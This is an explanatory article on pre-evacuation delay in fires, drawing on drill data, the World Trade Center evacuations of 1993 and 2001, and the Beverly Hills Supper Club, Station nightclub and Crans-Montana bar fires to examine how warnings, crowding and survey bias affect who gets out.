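The lounge bar offers a check. From its mean and standard deviation, the formulas give a median of 78 seconds and predict that one person in 40 would start after 173 seconds. The actual median was 76 seconds, and the last of the 39 people timed set off at 172. Applied to drills in the database, the method gives these estimates:

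| Unannounced drill | People timed | Average delay | Half have started by | 99% have started by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish cinema, alarm signal | 98 | 27 s | 27 s | 42 s |
| Marks & Spencer, Belfast | 122 | 37 s | 33 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 13-storey office, Canada | 458 | 1 min 24 s | 59 s | 7 min |
| 7-storey apartment building, Canada | 42 | 2 min 40 s | 1 min 52 s | 13 min |
| Cruise ship | 1,228 | 3 min 8 s | 2 min 9 s | 16 min |

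The typical office worker and the typical Belfast shopper started to leave less than half a minute apart, but the slowest 1% in the office started more than five minutes after the slowest 1% in the shop. Shop staff can see customers who haven't moved and speak to them, while someone in an office with the door shut may have nobody to prompt them.

Those last few people hold up the clearing of an uncrowded building, and they are also in the most danger because the fire has had the longest to grow by the time they move through it. An improvement in the average may not help them. In the Canadian office, about 12 of the 458 people would still not have started after five minutes. Halving the delay of everyone in the quicker half would cut the average by about 8 seconds without helping any of the 12. Halving the delay of only the slowest 5% would cut the average by about 9 seconds and reduce the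 12 to one or two.

This is why fire wardens who search each floor are useful, even if most people leave without them. An alarm that gets the fastest people moving a few seconds sooner helps much less.

### Do drills predict what happens in fires?

Delays in the fires in the database are much longer than in the drills. The comparison below leaves out the World Trade Center.

| Building | Average delay in drills, minutes | Average delay in fires, minutes |
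| --- | --- | --- |
| Offices | 0.5 to 2.7 | 5.4 (no alarm) |
| Apartments, alarm working well | 1.5 to 3.3 | none in the database |
| Apartments, poor alarm or early morning | 8.3 to 10.2 | 10.7 to 13.2 |
| Hotels | 1.5 to 2.3 | 21 and 74 (no alarm) |

Delays were longer in real fires than in drills, but not necessarily because the fires were real. The longest were in two American hotel fires where no alarm sounded, so they don't measure how quickly people respond to one. Researchers also relied on survivors' memories to time the delays in fires, whereas they often filmed people in drills. Where conditions were more alike, so were the delays. Apartment residents who could hardly hear the alarm in a drill took nearly as long as residents woken by fires in the early morning.

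That is reasonable support for using drills to predict how people respond to a particular warning, but it comes from very few fires. Smoke could make people leave sooner than in a drill, or block their way and keep them inside. The buildings aren't a representative sample either. Almost 40% of the cases in the database come from Sweden and the United States, while Noumeur and colleagues note that over 95% of fire deaths and injuries happen in low- and middle-income countries.

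A drill is a much worse guide to whether people will get the warning. Researchers choose a busy time, check their equipment, and run the drill in a building whose managers have agreed to cooperate. In the fatal shop fires, nobody raised the general alarm until it was almost too late. In the American office building, the alarm worked, but the system gave contradictory instructions, and many of the wardens had already gone home.

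Managers could include some of these failures in their drills. In the bar, a doorman blocked the function room's second exit, as a fire might have. An office could hold a drill late in the afternoon without its usual wardens, and a shop could hold one while customers are queuing at the tills.

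## The World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001

In a drill, researchers make sure that people get the warning. But people in the twin towers of New York's World Trade Center twice had to decide without reliable instructions whether to leave, after a bombing in 1993 and during the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The 1993 bombing

At 12:18 p.m. on 26 February 1993, a terrorist bomb exploded in a car park beneath the World Trade Center and killed six people. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) describe what followed in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the 2001 collapse of the towers. The bomb disabled the emergency communication systems, so nobody could give the planned instructions. Smoke rose through the lift shafts and stairwells, and within about a minute people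 on the 44th floor of the north tower could see only about 30 centimetres ahead.

Many people began to leave early without guidance. They met thicker smoke as they went down, and the emergency lighting in the stairs failed after about an hour and a quarter. People from the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out. The offices were empty after about four hours, but it took eight to free the last people from the lifts. More than 1,000 people were injured, mostly by smoke, though none died of inhaling it. That was partly luck, because there was little in the basement to burn and the fumes thinned out as they spread.

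For *Human Behavior In The World Trade Center Evacuation*, Fahy and Proulx (1997) sent a survey to about 1,600 employees and tenants on the towers' fire safety team, and just over a quarter replied. Team members had more training than most occupants, and some had duties such as searching their floor. Someone with search duties may have responded first and still left last, so the times when team members started to leave are a poor guide to when other occupants did.

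People in the towers had other reasons to hesitate. In August 1977, someone phoned a television station at 9:45 a.m. with a bomb threat against the World Trade Center, but the evacuation began only after noon. Even then, many people were reluctant to go because employers had docked their wages for leaving during earlier incidents.

### What changed before 2001

After the bombing, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran the towers, spent $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. It put luminous paint on the stairs, gave the stairwell lights several power supplies, and installed a new alarm system with three separate data lines and duplicate controls. Floor wardens received torches, whistles and special training.

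The towers' policy was to hold a fire drill every six months, with three days' notice to tenants and a loudspeaker announcement just beforehand. People gathered near a stairwell, where wardens told them to obey instructions and said that in a fire they would normally go to three floors below the fire. About two-thirds of the 2001 evacuees had taken part in a drill in the previous year. They had practised gathering and waiting for instructions, which made sense for a fire on one floor but was less useful if no instructions came.

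EHS Today's *1993 WTC Bombing Probably Saved Lives on 9/11* (2004) reported that better plans, signs and lighting had helped more people survive. Gershon (2011), who led a Columbia University survey of evacuees, also says that changes made after the bombing helped people get out faster. Evacuees in 2001 often said the luminous markings helped, which supports this.

The towers were also much emptier in 2001. About 17,400 people were inside when the first aircraft struck, while about 50,000 had evacuated in 1993. In NIST's simulations of an undamaged tower, 25,500 people needed 114 to 142 minutes to get out, and 8,800 people needed 52 to 71 minutes. The smaller number of people could therefore have halved the evacuation time on its own, so the improvements can't account for all of the reduction.

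### The north tower: a jolt and no instructions

At 8:46 a.m. on 11 September 2001, a hijacked airliner hit the north tower between floors 93 and 99. It destroyed all three stairwells and the lifts as far down as floor 92. About 8,900 people were in the building.

No fire alarm sounded in the north tower, according to McConnell, Boyce and colleagues (2010), in *The UK 9/11 evacuation study*. Staff at the fire command station in the lobby tried repeatedly to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the impact had damaged essential equipment and nobody upstairs heard them.

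The first cue was usually the impact. Of the 126 north tower survivors McConnell and colleagues studied, 97% felt it and 65% heard it, while only 9% saw smoke or fire inside the building among their first cues.

| First action | Floors 1–42 | Floors 43–76 | Floor 77 and above | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looked for information | 29% | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Collected belongings | 9% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
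| Told others to leave | 16% | 19% | 4% | 15% |
| Started to leave | 11% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Waited for information or instructions | 18% | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| Took cover, fought fire or blocked smoke | 4% | 5% | 17% | 7% |

Even after the impact shook their building, only one in ten of the 126 people studied began by leaving. But only three began by continuing to work, and two-thirds had started to leave by their third action. Averill and colleagues found that the median delay before starting to leave was 3 minutes for people up to floor 76 and 5 minutes for those on floors 77 to 91.

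This was a fairly quick response for a building with no alarm and no announcements. In the Newcastle station, a crowd that heard only a bell stood still for eight minutes. The jolt was much stronger evidence of danger than a bell, because a jolt strong enough to bring down ceiling tiles seldom has a harmless cause.

People had to guess what had happened. One survivor on the 13th floor thought it might have been "a steam explosion" and at first felt in no danger, but rated the risk as high by the time they decided to leave. Another survivor, on the 90th floor, saw flames coming towards them.

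Five of the 126 started to leave only after the second aircraft had hit the south tower, more than 16 minutes after the first impact. Three were on the upper floors, where smoke or flames had blocked their way. The other two were lower down and hadn't thought they were in danger. In a study that recorded only starting times, all five would look equally slow to respond.

### The south tower: sixteen minutes and two instructions

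People in the south tower had a different first cue, the plane hitting the north tower. Their own building was undamaged until a second airliner hit it 16 minutes later, at 9:03, and nobody could have told them that this would happen.

At about 9:00, an announcement told people to return to their offices. Within a minute of the second impact, another told them to begin evacuating if conditions on their floor warranted it. Many survivors later said the announcements had held them back, mainly because of the instruction to return.

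That instruction was more reasonable than it looks now, because the fire was in another building and debris was falling outside. The towers' ordinary fire plan also kept most people inside and moved only those on or near the burning floor. But the instruction relied on the danger staying where it was, as the stay-put advice at Grenfell Tower later did.

The second announcement was little help to someone deciding whether to leave. Conditions on nearly every floor of the south tower were normal, so anyone who followed it literally had no reason to go. The relevant events were outside the building, and the announcement left the decision to people who might not know about them. It also contradicted what they had heard a minute or two earlier.

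Over 90% of the survivors had started to leave before the aircraft hit, and over 40% were already out of the building. About 16% of survivors used the lifts, against the usual advice for fires, and some of them got down from the upper floors much faster than they would have by the stairs.

Some people did turn back or stop. *The UK WTC 9/11 evacuation study* (Galea, Hulse and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews by a British project, treats interruption as a separate phase of the evacuation and gives the south tower announcements as an example. Pre-evacuation time doesn't capture this, because a person who sets off after two minutes, hears the announcement and goes back upstairs has a short pre-evacuation time but may still not get out.

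### What predicted delay

Averill and colleagues used their 803 telephone interviews to build what they called a causal model of delay, a chain of regressions in which the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of the next. In the north tower, the best predictors of delay were the floor a person was on, whether they had encountered cues such as smoke or damage, and whether they looked for more information. The process was much the same in the south tower, except that people who felt in immediate danger were also more likely to look for information.

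It may seem odd that smoke or a sense of danger could make someone leave later. The explanation is that a cue can affect delay in two ways:

total effect = direct effect + (extra searches for information × time each search takes)

Suppose that feeling in danger makes people hurry their other preparations, which saves 1 minute, but also leads them to make one extra search, which takes 1.6 minutes. They leave 0.6 minutes later. If it instead leads to one extra search for every two people, they leave 0.2 minutes sooner on average. The saving and the number of searches are invented, but they show how sound studies can reach different conclusions about whether fear delays people.

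Studies of the World Trade Center evacuation disagree about whether people who felt in more danger left sooner. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, found that people who thought the event more serious took longer to leave. Perceived risk had no direct effect, so the delay presumably came from what people did when they felt at risk, such as looking for information. The Columbia survey of 1,444 evacuees, mentioned in the first section, suggested the opposite. In the British interviews, north tower survivors who felt at high risk took an average of 5.3 minutes to leave, while those who felt at low risk took 6.7.

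The British figures compare the two groups without adjusting for floor or any other factor. The interviewers also asked how much risk people had felt when they decided to leave, and by then some who had felt safe at first had changed their minds. The low-risk average comes from only 13 people. This evidence doesn't establish whether a stronger sense of danger would have got people out sooner.

The two American analyses also seem to disagree about how floor height relates to delay. Averill and colleagues associate higher floors in the north tower with longer delays, while Kuligowski and Mileti associate longer delays with lower floors. Both used telephone interviews with survivors. Most likely, people near the impact took longer because they had to deal with smoke, debris and injured colleagues. Once a model allows for these conditions, people lower down may appear slower. In the British sample,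 nearly a fifth of those on floors 1 to 42 began by waiting for information or instructions, while nobody on the highest floors did.

Although the model is called causal, it isn't based on an experiment. As in the office fire in the previous section, people who stayed longer for some other reason also had more time to look for information.

### How long people spent milling

Galea and colleagues used the British interviews to estimate how much milling, or seeking information before acting, people did. They divided what north tower survivors did before leaving into information tasks, such as asking a colleague what had happened, and action tasks, such as collecting a bag or telling others to go. The average person did 1.5 information tasks and 2.5 action tasks, and only 9% did neither.

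People who did nothing first still took an average of 1.8 minutes to start. Galea and colleagues subtracted this from the times of people who had done only one type of task, then divided by the number of tasks. Each information task came to 1.56 minutes and each action task to 0.97 minutes. For the average person, that gives:

1.8 + (1.5 × 1.56) + (2.5 × 0.97) ≈ 6.6 minutes

Looking for information accounts for about 2.3 minutes of this, or a little over a third, and tasks such as collecting things and warning others account for about the same. In the British project, people who looked for information took 1.5 to 2.6 times longer to respond than those who didn't.

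The estimates of delay per task are far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Only 10 people had done just information tasks, and only 19 had done just action tasks. Galea and colleagues also couldn't time anyone exactly, so they placed each person in a time band and used its upper end. The figure of 6.6 minutes is therefore closer to the longest likely delay than to the typical one.

Searching for information seems to have taken much less time in that office fire, where each way of looking added only about 0.2 minutes. The office had a working voice system, so people there may have needed only to check what they had heard. In the north tower, people had to find out everything by looking out of windows, phoning and asking one another. Galea and colleagues suggest that a communication system built to survive an attack could make many of these searches unnecessary. If so, it might have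 saved the average person a couple of minutes, provided its messages were right, unlike the announcements over the south tower's working loudspeakers that sent people back to their desks.

### Why the averages differ

Published figures for delay in the north tower range from 3 minutes to nearly 7, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | People | Delay before leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
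| Averill and colleagues | About 440, by telephone | Median of 3 minutes up to floor 76, and 5 minutes on floors 77–91 |
| McConnell and colleagues | 126, interviewed in person | 85% left within 8 minutes |
| Galea and colleagues | 119 from the same project | 13% left within 1 minute, 78% after 1 to 8 minutes, 9% later |
| Galea and colleagues, by perceived risk | 43 of those interviewed | Average longest likely delay of 5.3 minutes (high risk) or 6.7 minutes (low risk) |

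A few people who start late raise the mean delay but hardly affect the median. If delays followed the log-normal pattern described in the first section, with a median of 3 minutes and 9% of people taking more than 8, the mean would be about 3.9 minutes. Calculating the mean from the upper end of each time band would raise it further. A median of 3 minutes and an average of 6 could therefore come from much the same behaviour.

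The definitions differ slightly too. The British researchers measured the time until someone moved towards an exit. The American interviewers asked how long people had waited before starting to evacuate, but this was one of several questions about the time before they entered a stairwell or lift, so some people may have included the walk across the floor. That would seldom add more than a minute.

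Another widely quoted figure measures the share of occupants who survived, not how long they delayed. *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, which reports the Columbia survey, estimates that 87% of occupants got out in less than two hours. Both towers had collapsed within 102 minutes of the first impact, so everyone who got out did so in less than two hours.

### What delay cost

Most people below the impact in the north tower had more than enough time to get out. From the British interviews, Galea and colleagues calculated that survivors walked down the stairs at an average of 0.29 metres per second, after adjusting for the stops they could identify. At that pace, walking down would take about 69 minutes from floor 90 and 43 minutes from floor 60. People at the top of the south tower had far less time, because they had to get below floor 78 before the second aircraft hit.

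The table shows how late someone could have left. The north tower rows include no time for stops, so anyone held up on the stairs would have needed to start earlier. The south tower rows use speeds from evacuation drills, 2.5 floors a minute on free-flowing stairs and 1.1 in a crush.

| Starting point | What they had to do | Latest start after the first impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North tower, floor 60 | Get out before the collapse | 59 minutes |
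| North tower, floor 90 | Get out before the collapse | 33 minutes |
| South tower, floor 85, clear stairs | Get below floor 78 before the second impact | 13 minutes |
| South tower, floor 105, clear stairs | Get below floor 78 before the second impact | 5 minutes |
| South tower, floor 105, crowded stairs | Get below floor 78 before the second impact | Too late from the start, except by lift |

A five-minute delay made little difference to most people in the north tower but could be fatal at the top of the south tower, although nobody could have known this at the time.

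About 1,500 occupants of the north tower died in 2001, and all but an estimated 107 were on floor 92 or above. The people on those floors had no usable stairs or lifts, and police ruled out a helicopter rescue from the roof because of the heat and smoke. These people made up about two-thirds of the occupants who died in the two towers, and leaving sooner could not have saved them.

About 630 people died in the south tower, and only 11 of them had started the morning below floor 78. Averill and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of the people above floor 78 got below the impact zone before the aircraft hit. At least 18 more escaped afterwards by the one stairwell that was still passable. If the people who died and these 18 made up the remaining quarter, about 1,900 people saved themselves by leaving early. Had they all stayed, deaths in the south tower might have been four times as high.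 The estimate is rough, partly because some people died on floor 78 itself, but leaving early clearly saved many lives.

Delay probably contributed to some of the 118 deaths lower down, but those people had not necessarily ignored a warning. Some were injured or couldn't get out of damaged offices. About 6% of survivors reported a condition that slowed them down, such as a recent injury. In the north tower, people who had difficulty walking gathered at a rest station somewhere between floors 12 and 20. An order to leave reached them less than 10 minutes before the building fell, and it is unclear whether they all survived.

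The same delays could have killed many more people if there had been less time to leave. Galea and colleagues simulated 8,239 people leaving the north tower from below the impact, assuming no serious damage to their route. When everyone started immediately, they were all out after 53 minutes. With starting times based on the interviews, it took about 85 minutes, probably because a few people had set off very late. Reducing everyone's walking speed by a fifth added only about 4 minutes. The south tower stood for 56 minutes after it was hit. If the north tower had fallen as quickly, everyone in the simulation without delays would have been out, but some people in the simulation based on the interviews would still have been inside.

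The early hour also saved many lives, because thousands of workers and visitors had not yet arrived. Averill and colleagues estimated that if each tower had held 19,800 people, about 14,000 across both towers would have been unable to get out. Galea and colleagues estimated that if the north tower alone had held 25,500 people, including visitors, 7,492 would have died, 3,108 of them on the stairs.

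If the south tower had been that full, even a perfect alarm at the first impact, at 8:46, could not have got everyone out before the collapse 72 minutes later. In NIST's simulations, even an undamaged tower with 19,800 occupants took at least 92 minutes to empty. The limit would have been how many people the exits could take, as in the packed hall in the first section.

### Who is missing from the surveys

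All these studies questioned only survivors, which biases the results much less for some parts of the towers than for others. Below floor 92 of the north tower, about 7,500 people were in a position to leave and 107 of them died. Leaving out that 1 or 2% can't change the median delay much.

In the south tower, by contrast, most people had begun to leave while the building was still undamaged, without waiting for an order. Over 90% of survivors had started to leave before the second impact. That figure excludes the 630 people who died. Including them, the share would be about 83% if none of them had started to leave and about 91% if all of them had.

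A survey of survivors from the floors above 78 would badly understate how many people had waited too long. By the rough estimate above, about 99% of those survivors had got below the impact zone in time, compared with only 75% of everyone who had been on those floors.

Some survivors are also missing from the data. Averill and colleagues drew 26,000 names from the lists of people with building passes, but could reach about half of them. The response rate was about 23%, and it fell to 13% for floors 76 to 91 of the north tower, where they completed 34 interviews. They gave each of these about twice the weight of an interview from the lowest floors, which corrects for the small number of replies but can't show whether people who didn't reply had waited longer or seen worse things. The longer median delay of 5 minutes near the impact therefore comes from very few people.

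Researchers on the British project wrote to 3,064 people on a health register, and 9.3% signed up. More than a fifth of the people they interviewed had been through the 1993 evacuation, compared with 16% of evacuees in the NIST survey. The volunteers may have been unusually interested in evacuation, or more willing to talk because they had acted well that day. Averill and colleagues also collected 745 published accounts, but warned against generalising from them because journalists may have favoured dramatic stories.

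Memory adds further errors, because few people look at a clock while deciding whether to leave, and the interviews took place long afterwards. The British interviewers therefore asked people to place events before or after the impacts and collapses, whose times are known. This makes the answers more reliable but less precise, because most people in both towers set off between 8:47 and 9:03, when there was no such marker.

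The effect of the instruction to return to offices is even harder to measure. Survivors can describe hearing it and continuing down, or turning back and escaping later. Averill and colleagues also had emergency calls and interviews with relatives who had spoken to people inside, which give some evidence of what the dead knew and did. But no survey can count the people who were on their way down, heard the instruction, and were back above floor 78 when the aircraft hit.

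## Nightclub fires: Beverly Hills, The Station and Crans-Montana

A delay of a few minutes made little difference to most people in the north tower, which stood for 102 minutes, but people in a crowded nightclub may have less than two minutes to get out. They may also mistake flames for a stage effect, or a stranger with a microphone for part of the act.

### An announcement from the stage

A fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, killed 165 people on 28 May 1977. The club was a large complex of dining rooms, bars and function rooms. According to Corbett, in *The Beverly Hills Supper Club, 1977*, the fire began in a function room, the Zebra Room. Most of the dead were at the other end of the building in the Cabaret Room, where an audience was watching a comedy act.

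Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, pieced together a timeline from police statements, earlier investigations and photographs.

| Time, p.m. | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8:30 | A wedding party leaves the Zebra Room |
| 8:40 | An employee finishes tidying the room and leaves |
| 8:45 to 8:50 | Staff discover the fire |
| 9:00 | The banquet captain upstairs hears of it and starts sending people out |
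| 9:01 | Someone phones the emergency services |
| 9:04 | Firefighters arrive |
| 9:06 | A busboy tells the audience in the Cabaret Room |
| 9:20 | Everyone who could leave the Cabaret Room unaided has probably done so |

The building had no fire alarms, so someone had to find the fire and then tell everybody else. Smoke alone was a poor clue when more than a third of American adults smoked. Customers had complained that the main dining room was smoky at 7 p.m. and again at 7:30, more than an hour before the fire. When the staff began to react, they contradicted one another. A busser told one couple to leave, but their server told them to sit down and later told them to go.

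According to the Cincinnati television station WCPO, the busboy, 18-year-old Walter Bailey, bypassed reluctant superiors and interrupted the show, although he wasn't certain the fire would spread. In Norm.Vegas' *Forty Years Later, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire Still Haunts*, a reporter who interviewed him that night recalls that he borrowed the comedians' microphone, calmly said there was a fire in a nearby room, and pointed to the exits. Many people thought he was part of the act, including one witness quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Notorious Beverly Hills Supper Club fire killed dozens from the Miami Valley*.

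Bailey's announcement had the same content as the directive messages that worked in Newcastle, but it came from a teenager on a stage where the audience expected jokes. The checklist for public warnings includes the source as well as the content, and this audience had good reason to doubt him.

Audience members who doubted the announcement probably lost less time than the people who should have warned them earlier. Nobody timed how long the audience hesitated, but those who got out unaided did so within about 14 minutes of the announcement, which came 16 to 21 minutes after staff discovered the fire.

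An earlier warning might have emptied the room. It held about 1,200 people, so even if all 165 deaths happened there, more than 1,000 people got out in those 14 minutes, or about 74 a minute. At that rate, 1,200 people would need about 16 minutes. If someone had warned them at 8:50, the last could have been leaving at 9:06, when Bailey reached the microphone. The headcount and times are estimates, and some people may have left before he spoke, but people would probably have moved faster through clear air than they did through smoke.

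The room was also badly overcrowded. Young gives its approved limit as 617 people, while the Dayton Daily News puts the legal capacity at about 900. FireRescue1's *Beverly Hills Supper Club fire* reports that the club lacked required exits and firewalls. An early warning matters more in such a building, because a crowd that can't leave quickly has to start leaving sooner.

### What survivors of Beverly Hills described

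In a questionnaire after the fire, 86% of respondents said an employee had helped them find the exit they used. Staff evidently did much more than their jobs required, though the figure can't include anyone who looked for help and died without finding it.

The fire was also one of three cases in Johnson's *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987). Johnson argued that people in a crowd who do become selfish are still reasoning, but have come to believe that the ordinary rules of civility no longer apply and that everyone is now competing to get out. He found that most people in this fire kept cooperating, which is part of the evidence against panic in the Newcastle section.

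Survivors' accounts probably make a crowd look somewhat kinder than it was, because few people will volunteer that they pushed past someone who died. But the evidence for the main delay at Beverly Hills doesn't depend on those accounts. Firefighters were already at the building two minutes before anyone told the audience in the Cabaret Room about the fire.

### The first minutes at The Station

The Station, a small nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, caught fire on 20 February 2003 when the band's fireworks ignited polyurethane foam on the walls around the stage. The fire killed 100 people. A television cameraman was filming inside when it started, and his tape let investigators time the evacuation to within about two seconds. The timeline below comes from NIST's *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues, 2005).

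| Time after the foam ignited (min:sec) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0:11 | Band members notice the flames |
| 0:18 | The cameraman starts to leave, still filming |
| 0:24 | The first patrons visibly recognise the danger |
| 0:25 | Flames reach the ceiling on both sides of the stage |
| 0:30 | The band stops playing and most of the crowd starts to leave |
| 0:36 | The first emergency calls begin |
| 0:41 | The fire alarm sounds and its strobe lights flash |
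| 1:11 | The cameraman gets out, in a steady stream of people |
| About 1:30 | People block the front exit, and smoke is close to the floor |
| 1:42 | The camera records people piled up in the doorway |
| 4:08 | The last recorded escape through a window of the main bar |
| 5:21 | The first fire engine is at the scene |

The alarm sounded 17 seconds after patrons first recognised the danger and 11 seconds after most had begun to leave. The club's heat detection system triggered the alarm only when enough heat reached a detector, and anyone facing the stage could see the flames well before then.

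Survivors' statements confirm that people learned almost nothing new from the alarm. In *The Station Nightclub Fire*, Fahy, Proulx and Flynn (2011) analysed 355 survivors' statements to the police. Fahy (2013) later reported that, of the 277 people whose statements covered how they became aware of the fire, 90% knew at once. Another 5% noticed other people reacting, 3% heard from friends or others, and 2% noticed the heat or that the music had stopped. The alarm isn't on the list, and 23 survivors said they never heard it.

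Those 355 people were nearly all the survivors, a far larger share than any survey of World Trade Center survivors reached. But the police were gathering evidence for court cases, and some interviews ended once a witness had nothing more to offer the investigation, so many statements left out what the person had first thought or done.

### Seeing a fire and recognising it

Many people who noticed the flames did not realize how serious the fire was. Fahy could tell from 191 statements how serious people had thought the situation was. About 54% thought it was serious, and just over half of those (roughly 58 people) decided to leave immediately. Another 42% thought that the fire was part of the performance, that someone would put it out, that it would go out by itself or that it wasn't too bad. A few more watched to see what would happen or were transfixed.

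The 42% doesn't measure how many people mistook the fire for entertainment, because it also includes people who had other reassuring explanations. All of these explanations were plausible for a few seconds, because nearly everyone had seen the planned fireworks, and the first flames appeared beside them while the band was still playing.

Almost no one first learned of the fire from the music stopping, but most of the crowd began to move at about that time. The silence may have helped people decide what the flames meant. But the fire had also reached the ceiling by then. Either change could have ended their doubt, and the tape doesn't show how much each contributed.

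The audience at Beverly Hills had only a stranger's word that there was a fire in another room. At The Station, the fire soon became obvious, and people corrected a similar mistake within about half a minute, without help from an alarm.

### Why a quick start was not enough

Most people at The Station were moving 30 seconds after the first flame. That was fairly quick compared with the drills in shops and cinemas, where average delays were mostly about 20 to 40 seconds.

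They had about a minute left. When NIST rebuilt the stage and part of the dance floor and set fire to its own foam, conditions in the middle of the room became lethal in less than 90 seconds. NIST's *Key Findings and Recommendations for Improvement* also reports a computer simulation of the whole club, in which anyone still standing around the dance floor at that point would have been severely incapacitated or dead. Engineers would say the available safe egress time (ASET) there was about a minute and a half.

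Kenneth Kuntz, one of the investigators, told Claims Journal (2006) that most people couldn't get up in a restaurant and pay their bill in 90 seconds, let alone get 400 people to the same place at once. At least 455 people were in the club, about 50 more than its permitted maximum, and about two-thirds of them tried to leave by the main entrance. To reach the double doors to the street, they had to go through a single interior door and then a short hallway. People from different parts of the club converged there, and within 90 seconds a crush had almost stopped the flow.

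Two-thirds of 455 is about 300 people. Only 127 survivors are known to have left by the front door, some of them long after the crush began. Even if all 127 got out in the minute before the crush, the entrance let through at most about 127 people a minute. At that rate, if everyone had set off the instant the foam caught fire, the extra half-minute would have let out about 64 more people, and more than 100 of the 300 would still have been inside.

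That estimate is crude, since an earlier start might have brought on the crush earlier too, but it suggests that leaving sooner would have saved many people, though not everyone. A simulation by Galea, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Coupled Fire/Evacuation Analysis of the Station Nightclub Fire*, was even more sensitive to time. According to Young, it produced 180 deaths at first, and only 84 when the researchers delayed the fire by 15 seconds. They added the delay because the first result was too far above the 96 deaths that night. The model therefore can't confirm how many lives an extra 15 seconds would have saved, but it does show that a small difference in time separated the people who got out from those who didn't.

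A better alarm could have gained only part of that time. If the alarm had sounded at the first flame and the crowd had responded as fast as the Swedish cinema audiences, people would have started to leave after 18 to 27 seconds instead of 30, a gain of 3 to 12 seconds. Sprinklers could have done far more. *Reconstructing the Station Nightclub Fire*, by Bryner, Madrzykowski and Grosshandler, describes another NIST simulation, in which sprinklers put the fire out after about 114 seconds and conditions stayed survivable for the full five minutes simulated.

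Better use of the other exits, which were beside the stage, in the main bar and in the kitchen, would also have helped. Of the 82 customers who mentioned how well they knew the exits, 24 knew only the front door, and only 32 knew most or all of the exits. Fire soon closed off the stage door, and 13 survivors said a bouncer had blocked their way to it. Only 19 survivors left through the kitchen.

Some people did leave the crowd and find another way out. Of the 62 survivors who tried the front entrance and couldn't get through, 34 went out of a window and 25 found another door. In all, about 100 survivors escaped through windows, some after breaking the glass.

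NIST recommended that nightclubs give explicit evacuation directions before any public event. People would then hear about the other doors while they still had time to listen, which an alarm 41 seconds into the fire could not achieve. It also recommended staff training and evacuation plans for any club that can't be emptied within 90 seconds. Five members of The Station's staff told police they had received no emergency training.

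### Looking for companions

Most people had come with friends or family, which affected how they left. Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) used police, court and newspaper documents to study 179 groups at the club. They found that the number of dead and injured in a group depended on how far apart its members were when the fire started, how many close relationships it included, how well its members knew the club, and how long their routes out were. They concluded that the protection close ties can give in an emergency disappears when the danger is great enough.

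*A Computational Study of the Station Nightclub Fire Accounting for Social Relationships* (El-Tawil, Fang and colleagues, 2017), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests how that could happen. According to the paper, men who had separated from their groups tended to be at the bar, while the women were on the dance floor. When the fire started, they moved in opposite directions to look for each other and formed clusters that blocked other people.

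El-Tawil and colleagues also report that larger groups lost more members, partly because they had more members to lose. The last column below converts the reported averages into the share of members who died.

| People in the group | Average deaths per group | Share of members who died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 11% |
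| 7 | 3.00 | 43% |
| 8 | 2.50 | 31% |
| 9 or more | 3.41 | 38% at most |

People in large groups still seem to have been at greater risk, but the pattern is much less regular. Groups of six did best, which is probably chance. Larger groups were more spread out, so their members would have had further to go to find one another. But crowding predicted deaths too, and large groups may have been standing in the most crowded places.

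Survivors' statements offer less support for the idea that many people went searching for their companions. Of the 153 survivors Fahy found who said whether they had looked, 124 were already with their group, 16 didn't try to find the others, and 13 looked for some or all of them. People who went back across the dance floor to find someone were among the least likely to survive and give a statement, so these figures don't refute El-Tawil and colleagues. The true share of searchers is probably higher than 13 in 153, but nobody can say by how much.

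Most people would also want to find their partner before leaving. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005), a research review, found that people typically seek familiar people and places instead of fleeing, sometimes for so long that they endanger themselves. That tendency could explain why people at The Station searched for companions and why so many headed for the front door. The same behaviour would do little harm in an office where people had ten minutes to spare.

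### Le Constellation and the guests who filmed

A fire broke out in Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana, at about 1:30 a.m. on 1 January 2026. According to Aletihad's *Swiss authorities launch probe after deadly ski resort fire* (2026), young people celebrating the New Year had packed the bar. The fire killed 41 people, most of them teenagers, and injured 115, according to The Peninsula's *Crans-Montana mayor quizzed for first time over fire disaster* (2026). News reports from the first week give the earlier toll of 40.

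A popular explanation for the deaths is that guests filmed the fire instead of fleeing. To test this properly, investigators would need to establish how long after ignition people were filming, how fast the fire grew, when any alarm sounded, and when the way out became blocked. The Standard's *Ten months in, the sprawling probe into Swiss fire disaster* reported that the criminal investigation could last several years.

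The Station fire gives some reason to doubt that smartphones explain the delay. The club burned four years before the first iPhone went on sale, yet most of its customers took about half a minute to start leaving, and many thought at first that the fire was harmless or under control. Someone who films a fire for ten seconds may be making the same mistake, and might have spent those ten seconds watching even without a phone.

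Filming doesn't always delay people. The cameraman at The Station started for the door 12 seconds before most of the crowd and kept recording as he went. He was a professional, so he wasn't a typical guest, but his tape shows that someone filming a fire may already be leaving.

Clips also give a biased picture of a crowd because they overrepresent people who stayed to film. Those who ran for the exit at the first flame left no footage of the fire, and a clip full of raised phones can't show how many people had already left.

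The guests depended on the exits, however they responded to the fire. In Swissinfo's *Service door at Crans-Montana bar was locked on night of fire*, the owner says that a service door was locked, but this doesn't establish that anyone tried to use it. The local authorities admitted that they had carried out no periodic inspections of the bar between 2020 and 2025 (Oelofse, 2026, *Swiss NYE fire*). When officials inspected other premises after the fire, most of their complaints were about the layout of escape routes and whether they were clear, according to blue News.

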